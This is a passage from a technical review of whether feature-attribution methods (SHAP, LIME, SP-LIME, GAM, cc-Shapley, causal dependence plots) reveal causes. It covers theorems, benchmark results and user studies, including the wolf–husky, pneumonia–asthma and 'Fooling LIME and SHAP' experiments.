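Theorem 4 gives a test for the first two kinds. Noise is independent of mood when nothing else is held fixed, so the analyst can discard it. But the theorem's proof covers only one path between the feature and the outcome. If noise also causes stress, and the model includes stress as a direct cause of mood, noise is associated with mood and passes the test even though it isn't a direct cause.

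Cheng and colleagues say that a causal interpretation becomes impossible if some hidden cause has neither an activator nor a proxy. That seems too pessimistic, because a hidden cause that is unconnected to the features only adds noise to the outcome. In the first world, something unrecorded must explain the 20% of people whose mood does not match their sleep, yet the change of 0.6 is exactly right.

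### Random graphs and car insurance

To check Theorem 1, Cheng and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, drew 10,000 cases from each and trained logistic regressions and random forests. They report that the direct causes and the features with nonzero changes agreed at rates mostly between 93% and 99%. The rates ranged from 84% to 99% with two to six hidden variables that had activators or proxies. Performance was worse when hidden causes had neither. With six such causes, logistic regression recovered about 70% of the direct causes.

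These figures support only half of the theorem. The paper's printed formula for agreement could never give a value below 100%, because it divides the size of the union of two sets by the size of one of them. Values below 100% make sense only if the calculation used the intersection instead. The figure is then the share of true direct causes that the method found, and a method that flagged every feature would score 100%. The paper attributes the fall with hidden variables to false discoveries along inducing paths, but false discoveries cannot lower this measure. In a separate count, there were between 2 and 10 such cases per 100 random graphs. That suggests they are uncommon in random graphs, but it does not show that they are uncommon in real settings such as hospitals and labour markets.

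Two further tests used data from published networks whose causal arrows are known. One describes car insurance. The outcome is the cost of damage to the customer's own car, and its direct causes are how badly the car was damaged, what it was worth and whether it was stolen. Turning each category into a yes/no column gave 80 features. Logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6% accuracy.

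| Ranking of the logistic regression's features | Columns in the top ten that belong to a direct cause | Direct causes represented |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in output | 6 | Damage, theft |
| Coefficient | 4 | Damage, theft, car value |
| Shapley effect | 4 | Damage, car value |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the average change comes closest to the truth, and it does have the most correct columns, all in the first six places. But if we count variables instead of columns, only the coefficients identified all three causes. Changing columns separately also creates impossible inputs, such as a car with both "severe damage" and "no damage" set to 1.

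Once the damage, value and theft are known, the severity of the accident adds no information about the cost, so an exact model would ignore it. The random forest ranked severe and moderate accidents fourth and fifth, with average changes of 0.17 and 0.16. The two models had the same training data and accuracy, but one was much further from the exact probabilities than the other. High accuracy on held-out cases is therefore weak evidence that the theorem's second condition holds. In the other test, on a water treatment network, logistic regression was 82.3% accurate, but only three of its top ten columns belonged to direct causes.

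The dates when features were recorded can show that they aren't effects of the outcome, but only outside knowledge can rule out hidden variables. The most favourable case that Cheng and colleagues describe is a closed world, in which a rule assigns the outcome label from the recorded features alone. A bank's past loan decisions would qualify if clerks followed a written rule and saw only the application form. A causal reading would then describe how the clerks labelled applications, but not what makes people repay.

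### Plots that take a causal graph as input

Partial dependence plots vary one feature and hold the others fixed, even when changing that feature would change the others. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes a method that accounts for these changes using a causal model of the features, which the user must supply with equations as well as a graph. For each value of the plotted feature, the method computes what each case's other features would have been, runs the trained model on the results and averages the outputs.

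They illustrate it with parental income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' starting salary $S$:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}.$$

If a model has learned the salary equation exactly, raising income from 0.5 to 1 while funding stays fixed lowers the predicted salary by $1^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Loftus and colleagues prove that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows this direct dependence. If funding responds to income, it rises by $2 \times (1^3 - 0.5^3) = 1.75$, so the predicted salary rises by 1. Plots of the two effects slope in opposite directions over this range, and both are correct because they measure different effects.

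The second plot depends on the arrow from income to funding. Suppose instead that living in a rich area raises parents' incomes and school funding, but income doesn't affect funding. If incomes track the area's wealth closely enough, the data could be identical. But raising one family's income would then lower the predicted salary by 0.75, so a user who supplied the wrong graph would get the sign of the effect wrong.

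Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves from several candidate graphs, which at least shows readers how much the choice of graph matters. An algorithm can also infer the graph from data. Loftus and colleagues applied the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of independence, to measurements of breast tumour cells. It connected cell size with cell shape but could not determine the direction of the arrow. A user can draw the plots for both directions but needs information from outside the data to choose between them.

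Even with the right graph, these plots show the model's prediction, not the outcome. A random forest trained on the salary data gave a direct dependence on income that rose where the true dependence falls. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) also uses causal methods to explain a model's predictions, but in terms of features people can interpret instead of individual pixels.

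### Breakfast, glucose and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a causal graph to correct a different error. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. The measured glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The carbohydrates in one breakfast have no effect on diabetes and are independent of it. But glucose is a collider, so carbohydrate intake becomes informative about diabetes once the glucose level is known. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% if the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, 21% for 60 grams and 0.2% for 90 grams. The probability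 falls because a large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes.

Ordinary Shapley values turn this into credit for the breakfast. For the patient with a reading of 130 who ate 30 grams of carbohydrates, glucose alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 17.7%, carbohydrates alone leave it at 15%, and both together raise it to 97%. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can enter gives carbohydrates a credit of 40 percentage points. Someone reading the values for many patients could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

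cc-Shapley keeps the averaging over orders but treats the other features, the context, as though somebody had set them. If $S$ is the context, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

If we set a patient's glucose by intervention, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so we could learn nothing about whether the patient has diabetes from knowing what they ate. If we set the breakfast instead, glucose would still depend on diabetes.

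| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates | 40 points | 0 |
| Glucose | 42 points | 42 points |
| Sum | 82 points | 42 points |

The misleading credit has gone. The cost is that the values no longer add up to the full rise from 15% to 97%.

cc-Shapley does not measure effects on the outcome. Glucose is a symptom in this example, so lowering it would not cure anyone, yet cc-Shapley still gives it 42 points. The method intervenes on the context but only observes the feature it scores. When sleep is the only feature, there is no context, so cc-Shapley returns the plain association in all three worlds. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, intervene on the scored feature as well. They give both glucose and carbohydrates zero, which is correct if the question is what would change a patient's diabetes.

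If the user wrongly draws carbohydrates and glucose as causes of diabetes, observing and intervening become the same in cc-Shapley, and the 40 points return. In this case the data offer some protection against the mistake. Under the wrong graph, breakfast and diabetes could be independent only if breakfast's direct effect on diabetes exactly cancelled its effect through glucose. Anyone who accepts faithfulness can therefore reject the graph. Independent causes that become associated once a third variable is known are one of the few patterns that reveal the direction of arrows.

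Martin and Haufe also learned graphs from data in 3,000 simulated systems with eight features. Their algorithm could do this because the systems were linear and the noise was not normally distributed, but these are also assumptions about the world. Where the context feature acted mostly as a collider, intervening on it removed the distortion caused by observing it. They tested one real dataset, on protein concentrations in cells, with a graph they treated as known. In that test, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein a mixed or negative relevance to another, while cc-Shapley preserved their slight positive association.

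The method assumes that no hidden variable confounds those in the graph. It also requires a lot of computation, because each feature needs two fitted models for every possible set of other features. With 30 features, that is more than 500 million sets per feature.

### SP-LIME and GAM

None of these results covers SP-LIME or GAM, but part of Cheng and colleagues' reasoning applies to the attributions that both methods use. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, an exact model depends only on direct causes, and integrated gradients give a weight of zero to any feature the model does not depend on. A feature with a positive share in a GAM explanation would then be a direct cause. This inference is less reliable for SP-LIME because LIME's weights contain sampling noise.

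GAM adds a grouping to the attributions, but this grouping has no causal reading even under ideal conditions. In the restaurant example, which meets those conditions, GAM splits the tables into two groups even though the same causes have the same effects on the bills in both.

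## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test an explanation method by building the answer into the data or the model and checking whether the method finds it. This answer can be either what the model uses or what causes the outcome.

Some tests plant a pattern in the data and assume that the trained model has learned it. *XAI-Units* (2025), which describes a collection of tests for attribution methods, warns against this assumption because different models can fit the same data. It considers a planted answer reliable only for a handcrafted model whose workings the experimenter knows. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids the problem for tabular data by computing the reference answer from how the model responds to changed inputs. This is a sound way to test whether an explanation identifies what the model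 uses, but not whether it identifies causes in the world.

### SP-LIME and the simulated user

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each model to ten features per review. The words that matter can be read directly from models this simple. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A cruder method, which removes the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

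This measure, recall, doesn't penalise false positives. Each explanation could list ten words, so if a model used only four, it could include those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The result is good evidence that LIME rarely misses a word the model uses. It is weaker evidence for SP-LIME, whose coverage score counts every non-zero weight, including those on irrelevant words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection step by adding ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class. The presence of an artificial feature therefore made one class twice as likely as the other in validation but carried no information in testing. They trained pairs of random forests until the two differed by at most 0.1% in validation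 accuracy but by at least 5% in test accuracy.

A simulated user then had to pick the better forest using explanations of a few validation reviews. The user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, counted how many predictions depended on those features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than any alternative. Its advantage over randomly selected LIME explanations was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

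The experimenters added the planted features according to the class, so these features predict the class without causing it. SP-LIME showed that a forest used the features, but not that they were non-causal. The experimenters told the simulated user which features to distrust. An artificial feature looks the same in the explanations as a word like "excellent", so a user who had not been told this would have had no reason to prefer either forest.

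Permutation importance would also have rated the artificial features as useful on the validation data. It would have scored them at about zero on the test data, but anyone with labelled test data could compare the accuracy of the two forests directly.

### GAM's two-feature data

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B, and two classes. In half the cases, A lies between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 1 and 2 for class 2, while B can be anything from 0 to 2. In the other half, B lies between 3 and 4 for class 1 and between 4 and 5 for class 2, while A can be anything from 3 to 5. Each feature therefore predicts the class in only half the cases. In a second version, A is the predictive feature in 75% of cases.

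A small network with four hidden units reached 99% accuracy. GAM then sorted the explanations of 2,000 test cases into two clusters:

| Cases where A is predictive | Local attributions | Cluster led by A | Cluster led by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | LIME | 953 cases, A has 93% of the weight | 1,047 cases, B has 95% |
| 50% | Integrated gradients | 610 cases, A has 89% | 1,390 cases, B has 99% |
| 75% | LIME | 1,436 cases, A has 94% | 564 cases, B has 87% |

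With LIME, the cluster sizes are close to the planted proportions, but this doesn't guarantee that the right cases are in each cluster. Ibrahim and colleagues planted a pattern in the data and assumed that the network had learned it. They did not plant a cause of the class, because their recipe chooses a case's class first and then draws A and B to match. Changing A would therefore not change the class.

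Integrated gradients gave a very different split on the same test cases. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the cluster sizes depended heavily on the baseline, and that with DeepLIFT the feature weights did too. These data have no natural baseline, so they searched for an input at which the network's output was neutral. But many inputs give a neutral output, and the choice among them matters. A network with four hidden units can classify the data perfectly by computing

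$$F(A,B) = \min(A,2) - 1 - 2\max(B-2,\,0) + 3\max(B-3,\,0)$$

and answering class 2 when $F$ is positive. $F$ is zero at both (1, 1) and (4, 4), the midpoints of the two halves. For a case with $A = 4$ and $B = 4.5$, integrated gradients gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −0.5 if the baseline is (1, 1). If the baseline is (4, 4), the weights are 0 and +0.5.

With two features, GAM sorts explanations by their leading feature. With the baseline (1, 1), A leads in all of the first half and in the class 2 cases of the second, so the clusters contain 1,500 and 500 cases. With the baseline (4, 4), they contain 500 and 1,500. A split such as 610 and 1,390 can therefore occur without any error in the network. A straight line from a baseline in one half to a case in the other also crosses a region without training data, so the attribution depends on how the network happens to behave there.

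Shuffling has the same problem with these data. In every real case, A and B are both low or both high. Shuffling A gives about half of the cases a value from the other half of the data, which produces combinations that the network has never seen. Consider two networks that classify every real case correctly but differ when A is low and B is high. One classifies such cases by A and the other by B. The importances are increases in the error rate, in percentage points:

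| Rule when A is low and B is high | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Classify by A | 37.5 | 25 |
| Classify by B | 25 | 37.5 |

For the network that classifies by B, shuffling A reduces accuracy to chance in the first half of the data and adds no errors in the second, so the overall error is 25%. Shuffling B reduces accuracy to chance in the second half. It also moves half of the cases in the first half into the empty corner, where the network follows the shuffled B and is wrong half the time, which raises the overall error to 37.5%.

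The two features play the same role in the planted pattern, so the ranking comes entirely from the network's behaviour on inputs that never occur. Conditional permutation would swap values only among cases in the same half, and would give both features 25 points for either network.

### Agreement with another model

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried GAM on real data, where the right answer is unknown, and compared its results with those of other models. One dataset describes mushrooms by 23 features, such as odour and spore-print colour, and the task is to predict which are poisonous. They ran GAM on attributions from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME. On average, seven of the top ten features matched the top ten of XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Two sets of ten features chosen at random from the 23 would share about four.

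The overlap suggests that the two models rely on similar information. But both learned from the same data, so they would also share any association that isn't causal. For example, odour was among the most important features with all three attribution methods, but changing a mushroom's odour would not change whether it is poisonous.

On the Iris data, GAM's three clusters matched the three species of flower almost perfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the feature weights in each cluster with the coefficients of a logistic regression and concluded that they corresponded, apart from petal length for one species. The leading features agree less well than that suggests:

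| Species | Leading feature in GAM's explanation | Feature with the largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Setosa | Sepal width, 61% | Petal length, to which GAM gives 3% |
| Versicolor | Petal length, 37% | Sepal width |
| Virginica | Petal width, 48% | Petal width |

Even close agreement among attribution methods would be weak evidence that they reflect causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler attributions with direct interventions on a network's internal features. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the measured effects. Individual attributions carried some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging them destroyed that information. This is a concern for any global summary that averages signed weights.

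Measuring an explanation's stability can't replace checking it against a known answer either. Sengupta and colleagues propose a reliability index that gives higher scores to explanations that change less when the input or model changes slightly, so a method that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

### Classifiers that hide a protected attribute

Tests on ordinary models don't account for a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built three classifiers intended to decide real cases purely by a protected attribute, so the right explanation of those decisions was that attribute. Two classifiers used race, one to label defendants as high risk and the other to predict which communities have high violent crime. The third used gender to judge credit applicants.

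LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 100% of held-out cases in the two race examples and 91% in the credit example. SHAP was harder to fool, but in the versions with one harmless feature it still failed to rank the protected attribute first in 84% to 100% of cases. Both methods test a model on altered inputs that often look unlike real ones, so the model can behave differently on those inputs than it does on real data.

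SP-LIME would inherit this fault, and so would GAM when it uses LIME. Explaining more cases would not help, because nearly every row of the table would name the harmless feature. Changing LIME's kernel width didn't help either.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, and Slack and colleagues' results suggest others. The attack failed when the classifier could not reliably distinguish altered inputs from real ones, which is another reason to use realistic copies, such as the real cases in DLIME. Classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both would have seen them disagree.

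On held-out cases, the classifier that hid its use of race from LIME still labelled every African American defendant, and nobody else, as high risk. The version built to fool SHAP followed the same rule in 91% of cases. The simplest defence is to compare the decisions with the defendants' race, which would show an auditor either pattern without an explanation method.

### A company that wants to keep its customers

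In the experiments so far, researchers chose in advance what a model uses or a pattern for it to learn. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues chose the causes of the outcome. They simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, trained XGBoost on eight recorded features and compared each feature's SHAP values with its true effect. The model had no data on how much each customer needs the product or how many bugs they encounter.

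| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers with less need |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
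| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Other features take the credit for part of the effect |
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | No error |

The three features with the highest average importance were discount, advertising spend and bugs reported. Two of them have no effect on renewals and the third has a small one. A chart of average importance doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a manager could conclude that all three raise renewals. The signed plots gave some warning, because they implausibly suggested that bugs raise renewals. But the apparent benefit of advertising was plausible, and a company could have spent money on it before discovering the mistake.

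The simulation's published code shows how hidden need reverses the sign for discounts. A customer whose need is one standard deviation above average gets a discount about 12 percentage points smaller, on average, than a customer whose need is one standard deviation below. This difference in need directly raises the first customer's log-odds of renewal by 2.5. (The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing.) A 12-point discount raises the log-odds by only 0.04. The effect of need is about 60 times larger, so it outweighs the effect of the discount.

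The error for advertising arose because XGBoost used advertising spend, which summarises two real causes, usage and the date of the last upgrade, in a single column. Once both causes are known, advertising spend adds no information about renewal, so an exact model would not use it. Better training could therefore remove this error in principle, but not the errors for discounts and bugs reported, which an exact model would also make.

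Sales calls influence renewal partly by producing other interactions with the customer, which the model received as a separate feature. Dillon and colleagues attribute the underestimate to this, but judging from their code, it seems to be only part of the reason. Each extra call raises the log-odds by about 0.27 in total, of which 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes through interactions and 0.126 through need. Need is hidden from the model, but usage, discounts and bug reports are all related to it, so the model can attribute some of the effect of calls to them. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, its plot came closer to the true effect. This works because the simulation assigns calls at random.

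Double machine learning is designed to estimate causal effects. It predicts both the feature and the outcome from the possible confounders, then tests whether the parts it could not predict are related. For advertising, it correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect, because need, a confounder, had not been recorded.

In the breakfast example, adjusting for measured glucose makes a harmless breakfast look protective against diabetes. This is a counterexample for Dillon and colleagues, who generally consider it safer to adjust for a feature when an analyst is unsure whether to.

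### Benchmarks with known causal effects

A single simulation can show that an error is possible but not how common it is. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 500 random causal systems of each of eight types. It defined a feature's true effect as the change in the average outcome when an intervention moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects for four of the types. FADO is the method the paper proposes.

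| Type of causal system | Permutation importance | SHAP | Plain correlation with the outcome | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 features, noise not normal | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 13 features, noise not normal | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Random neural networks, 5 features | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Hidden common causes, 5 features | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Permutation importance did worse than plain correlation on all eight types, and SHAP never did better than correlation. A likely reason is that plain correlations include effects that pass through mediators, which the importance scores tend to miss. More features mean more mediators, which fits the drop from 0.43 to 0.25. The comparison puts permutation importance at a slight disadvantage, because its scores have no sign and the true effects do. Still, plain correlations would have been a better guide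 to what to change than either explanation method.

FADO is a neural network trained on simulated datasets with known effects to estimate those effects from the data alone. It still cannot distinguish causal structures that produce identical data. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best such a network can do is average the effects over all the structures that fit the data, weighted by how common each was in training. If the three worlds of sleep and mood were equally common, its estimate would be $(0.6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.2$, which is wrong in all three. Its high scores in the table also come from tests on new systems of the same types it trained on.

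FADO did worse on a real experiment. A retailer had sent marketing emails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome, which predicts visits very well but cannot cause them. SHAP ranked this column first. FADO also estimated a large effect for it, 1.03, and an effect of −0.01 for the emails. On 124 other randomised trials, without such added columns, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. This is less impressive than it sounds, because comparing the two groups' averages in a randomised trial already gives the treatment effect.

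Smaller benchmarks isolate particular errors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) examines suppressor variables, which have no association with the outcome but help a model interpret another feature. Many popular attribution methods consistently assign importance to these variables. *Causal SHAP* (2025) found the opposite error in simulated health data in which diet and sleep affect both body mass index and cardiovascular risk. Standard SHAP scored diet and sleep near zero. If the model relied on body mass index instead of diet and sleep, those scores described the model correctly.

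Methods that receive the true causal graph do much better. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) modified integrated gradients so that changing a feature also changes the features it affects. They compared the resulting rankings with how much intervening on each feature is known to change a model's prediction, including through its effects on other features. For features with no causes in the graph, their method matched the correct ranking almost perfectly. A version of Shapley values that uses the graph came close, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional SHAP fell well short.

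The experimenters gave both successful methods the exact equations linking the features, so this test shows how much causal knowledge helps, but not how to get it. In further tests, deleting or reversing arrows in the graph made the new method worse, but adding false arrows did little harm. Michiels and colleagues also warn that the new method is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, because it can assign importance to features that the model does not use.

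Even complete causal knowledge may not give a single correct ranking. The benchmark in *CAS* (2026) has three treatments whose effects depend on one another. In its middle scenario, for a person with average values on every background variable, the second treatment raises the outcome by 0.35 on its own. It raises the outcome by 1.25 if the person also gets the first treatment, and lowers it by 0.40 if they also get the third. The benchmark uses Shapley values to combine these effects into a single value of 0.425 for the second treatment, but a doctor whose patient already takes the third treatment needs the −0.40.

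## Studies of users and of published research

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead its reader. Most user studies have tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model, while fewer have tested whether people mistake an important feature for a cause.

### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They asked the workers to choose the better of two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One had been trained on the original messages, and the other on a copy that left out many words useful only in those messages. To check which was better, the researchers tested both on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism.

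| Training messages | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. The workers instead saw explanations of up to six words for each of six documents. The explanations came from either LIME or the cruder word-removal method, and the documents came from either the submodular pick or a random draw, making four conditions with 100 workers each. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four. The submodular pick greatly improved their choices over random selection, and LIME did better than the cruder method with either selection.

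In another experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words each, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each person's deletions, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. It rose more when SP-LIME selected the explanations than when they were selected at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work.

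This is good evidence that explanations can help people build models that work on new data. But the words the workers kept were not causes of the outcome either. A message contains the word "God" because it is about religion, so the word is an effect of the subject. The workers used their knowledge of what the words meant to separate associations that would hold on other websites from coincidences in one newsgroup.

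In the best-known of these experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, and answered the questions again.

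| Students who | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also did not test how SP-LIME selects examples, because the researchers chose the photographs. The explanations showed the students that the classifier used snow, but the students already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A biologist looking at the importance of 300 molecules in a tumour often has no such knowledge.

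### Surveys about GAM

Ibrahim and colleagues ran two surveys using applications for home equity credit, where the outcome was whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments. For the first, they trained a network on seven useful features and three columns of random noise, and removed the feature names. They showed GAM's explanation as a bar chart to 55 Mechanical Turk workers and asked them to remove the three least important features. The workers chose the noise columns in 94% of cases.

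Without names, the workers could only compare the lengths of the bars. The result shows that the chart was easy to read and that the noise had the shortest bars, but not that a person could use the chart to recognise a feature that predicts well for a bad reason, as the snow did.

In the second survey, 55 credit modelling practitioners compared explanations from GAM and SP-LIME and said which would more intuitively help them improve the model. Their answers were split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. With this sample size, a share of one third has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. It also measured only preferences and did not test whether either method helped practitioners improve a model.

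No participants in these five studies were asked whether changing a feature would change the outcome, so the studies can't show how often people read the explanations causally.

### Filling in what a score leaves out

People often infer more from an importance score than it contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants understood very well how much a model relied on each feature, but wrongly inferred from the scores whether a feature had pushed a particular prediction up or down. This would be a serious mistake with permutation importance, which ignores the direction of an effect.

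Users can misread a local score even when they can see its sign. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that participants often read the ranking and direction of local scores correctly, but some thought they could tell from a negative contribution of a feature's current value how the prediction would change if the value rose. The loan applicant with an income of £40,000 would make the same mistake by treating an attribution as advice about earning more. Participants also assumed that a pattern seen for one applicant would hold for others.

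Besides making these mistakes about the program, people also use its explanations to draw conclusions about the world. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, found that participants tended to use importance scores to decide where to act. One participant, considering how to improve her health, said that the scores identify the main factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". In the simulated system with five features, this strategy would start with the two features that were effects of the outcome, which had the highest scores but no influence on it.

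Prior knowledge protects people from such mistakes only when it is correct and they apply it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they used explanations of income predictions. They often checked the weights against their own intuition, as in "it is saying occupation is a big deal, and I agree". People who check this way can catch an absurd feature, but they will accept any non-causal feature that sounds plausible, such as advertising spend in the subscription example.

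In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model to help judge who was at risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature that conflicted with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution", meaning that the counsellors gave the conflicting feature too large a causal role and neglected the others. That is plausible, but distraction could also explain the worse decisions.

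More explanations do not always make people more critical. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone, although school grades were available. Larger amounts of supposedly explanatory material could increase people's unwarranted trust in the model. Much of this material repeated facts about the training data or gave overall accuracy without context. The husky explanations reduced trust, perhaps because they showed the flaw and little else.

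### How data scientists use the tools

Technical training helps less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either SHAP or the built-in charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had altered the data to imitate common problems. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

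Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious about age, and only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the session, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

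Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score on the chart of global importance, and 48% did not understand it at all. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on how ready for use they thought it was or on how many voiced a suspicion. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to be more reluctant to use the model.

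Some survey answers contain causal stories, though the survey did not measure causal beliefs. One participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Such stories are easy to invent for almost any feature, so they are poor evidence that the feature is a cause.

### Whether a warning helps

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, come closest to measuring the causal mistake itself. They asked 93 people to consider nine factors when advising a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others are more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse flat, or have nothing to do with salary, such as an office plant.

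One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The last group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, which describes a change that would have led to a different prediction. For instance, they were told that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they expected people with it to earn more, and on whether they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of raising his salary.

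The explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend the factors than either of the other groups. This effect was fairly small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation. The explanations did not detectably change how well people expected the factors to predict salary, compared with the group that saw only the prediction. A stronger association could be a legitimate reason to take a causal link more seriously, but participants seem to have become readier to act without believing the association was stronger.

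In a second experiment with 271 people, about half of each group also read a note saying that factors correlated with a higher salary do not necessarily cause it. For the two groups told about the AI system, the note added that such systems learn correlations, and for the group that received explanations, it extended the warning to those explanations. The note lowered the explanation group's recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But among people who did not read the note, seeing only the prediction already raised recommendations above those of the group told nothing about AI. The warning may therefore have removed only the part of the effect that the explanations added.

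Participants were also likely to notice the warning, because they saw it on a page of its own and again before the questions. A sentence in a paper's methods section will probably have less effect. The size of the effect may also differ for importance scores, because a counterfactual explanation describes a change to Tom, which suggests a causal reading more directly than a bar chart does.

### Asthma and pneumonia

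A project in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Reading the pattern as causal could have done serious harm, since hospitals might then have treated patients with asthma at home.

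Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma under ordinary care. Asthma raises this to 15%, but intensive care reduces it to 5%, and every patient with asthma receives intensive care. An accurate model will predict a risk of 5% with asthma and 10% without. If the hospital relies on the model and gives patients with asthma ordinary care, 15% of them will die instead of 5%.

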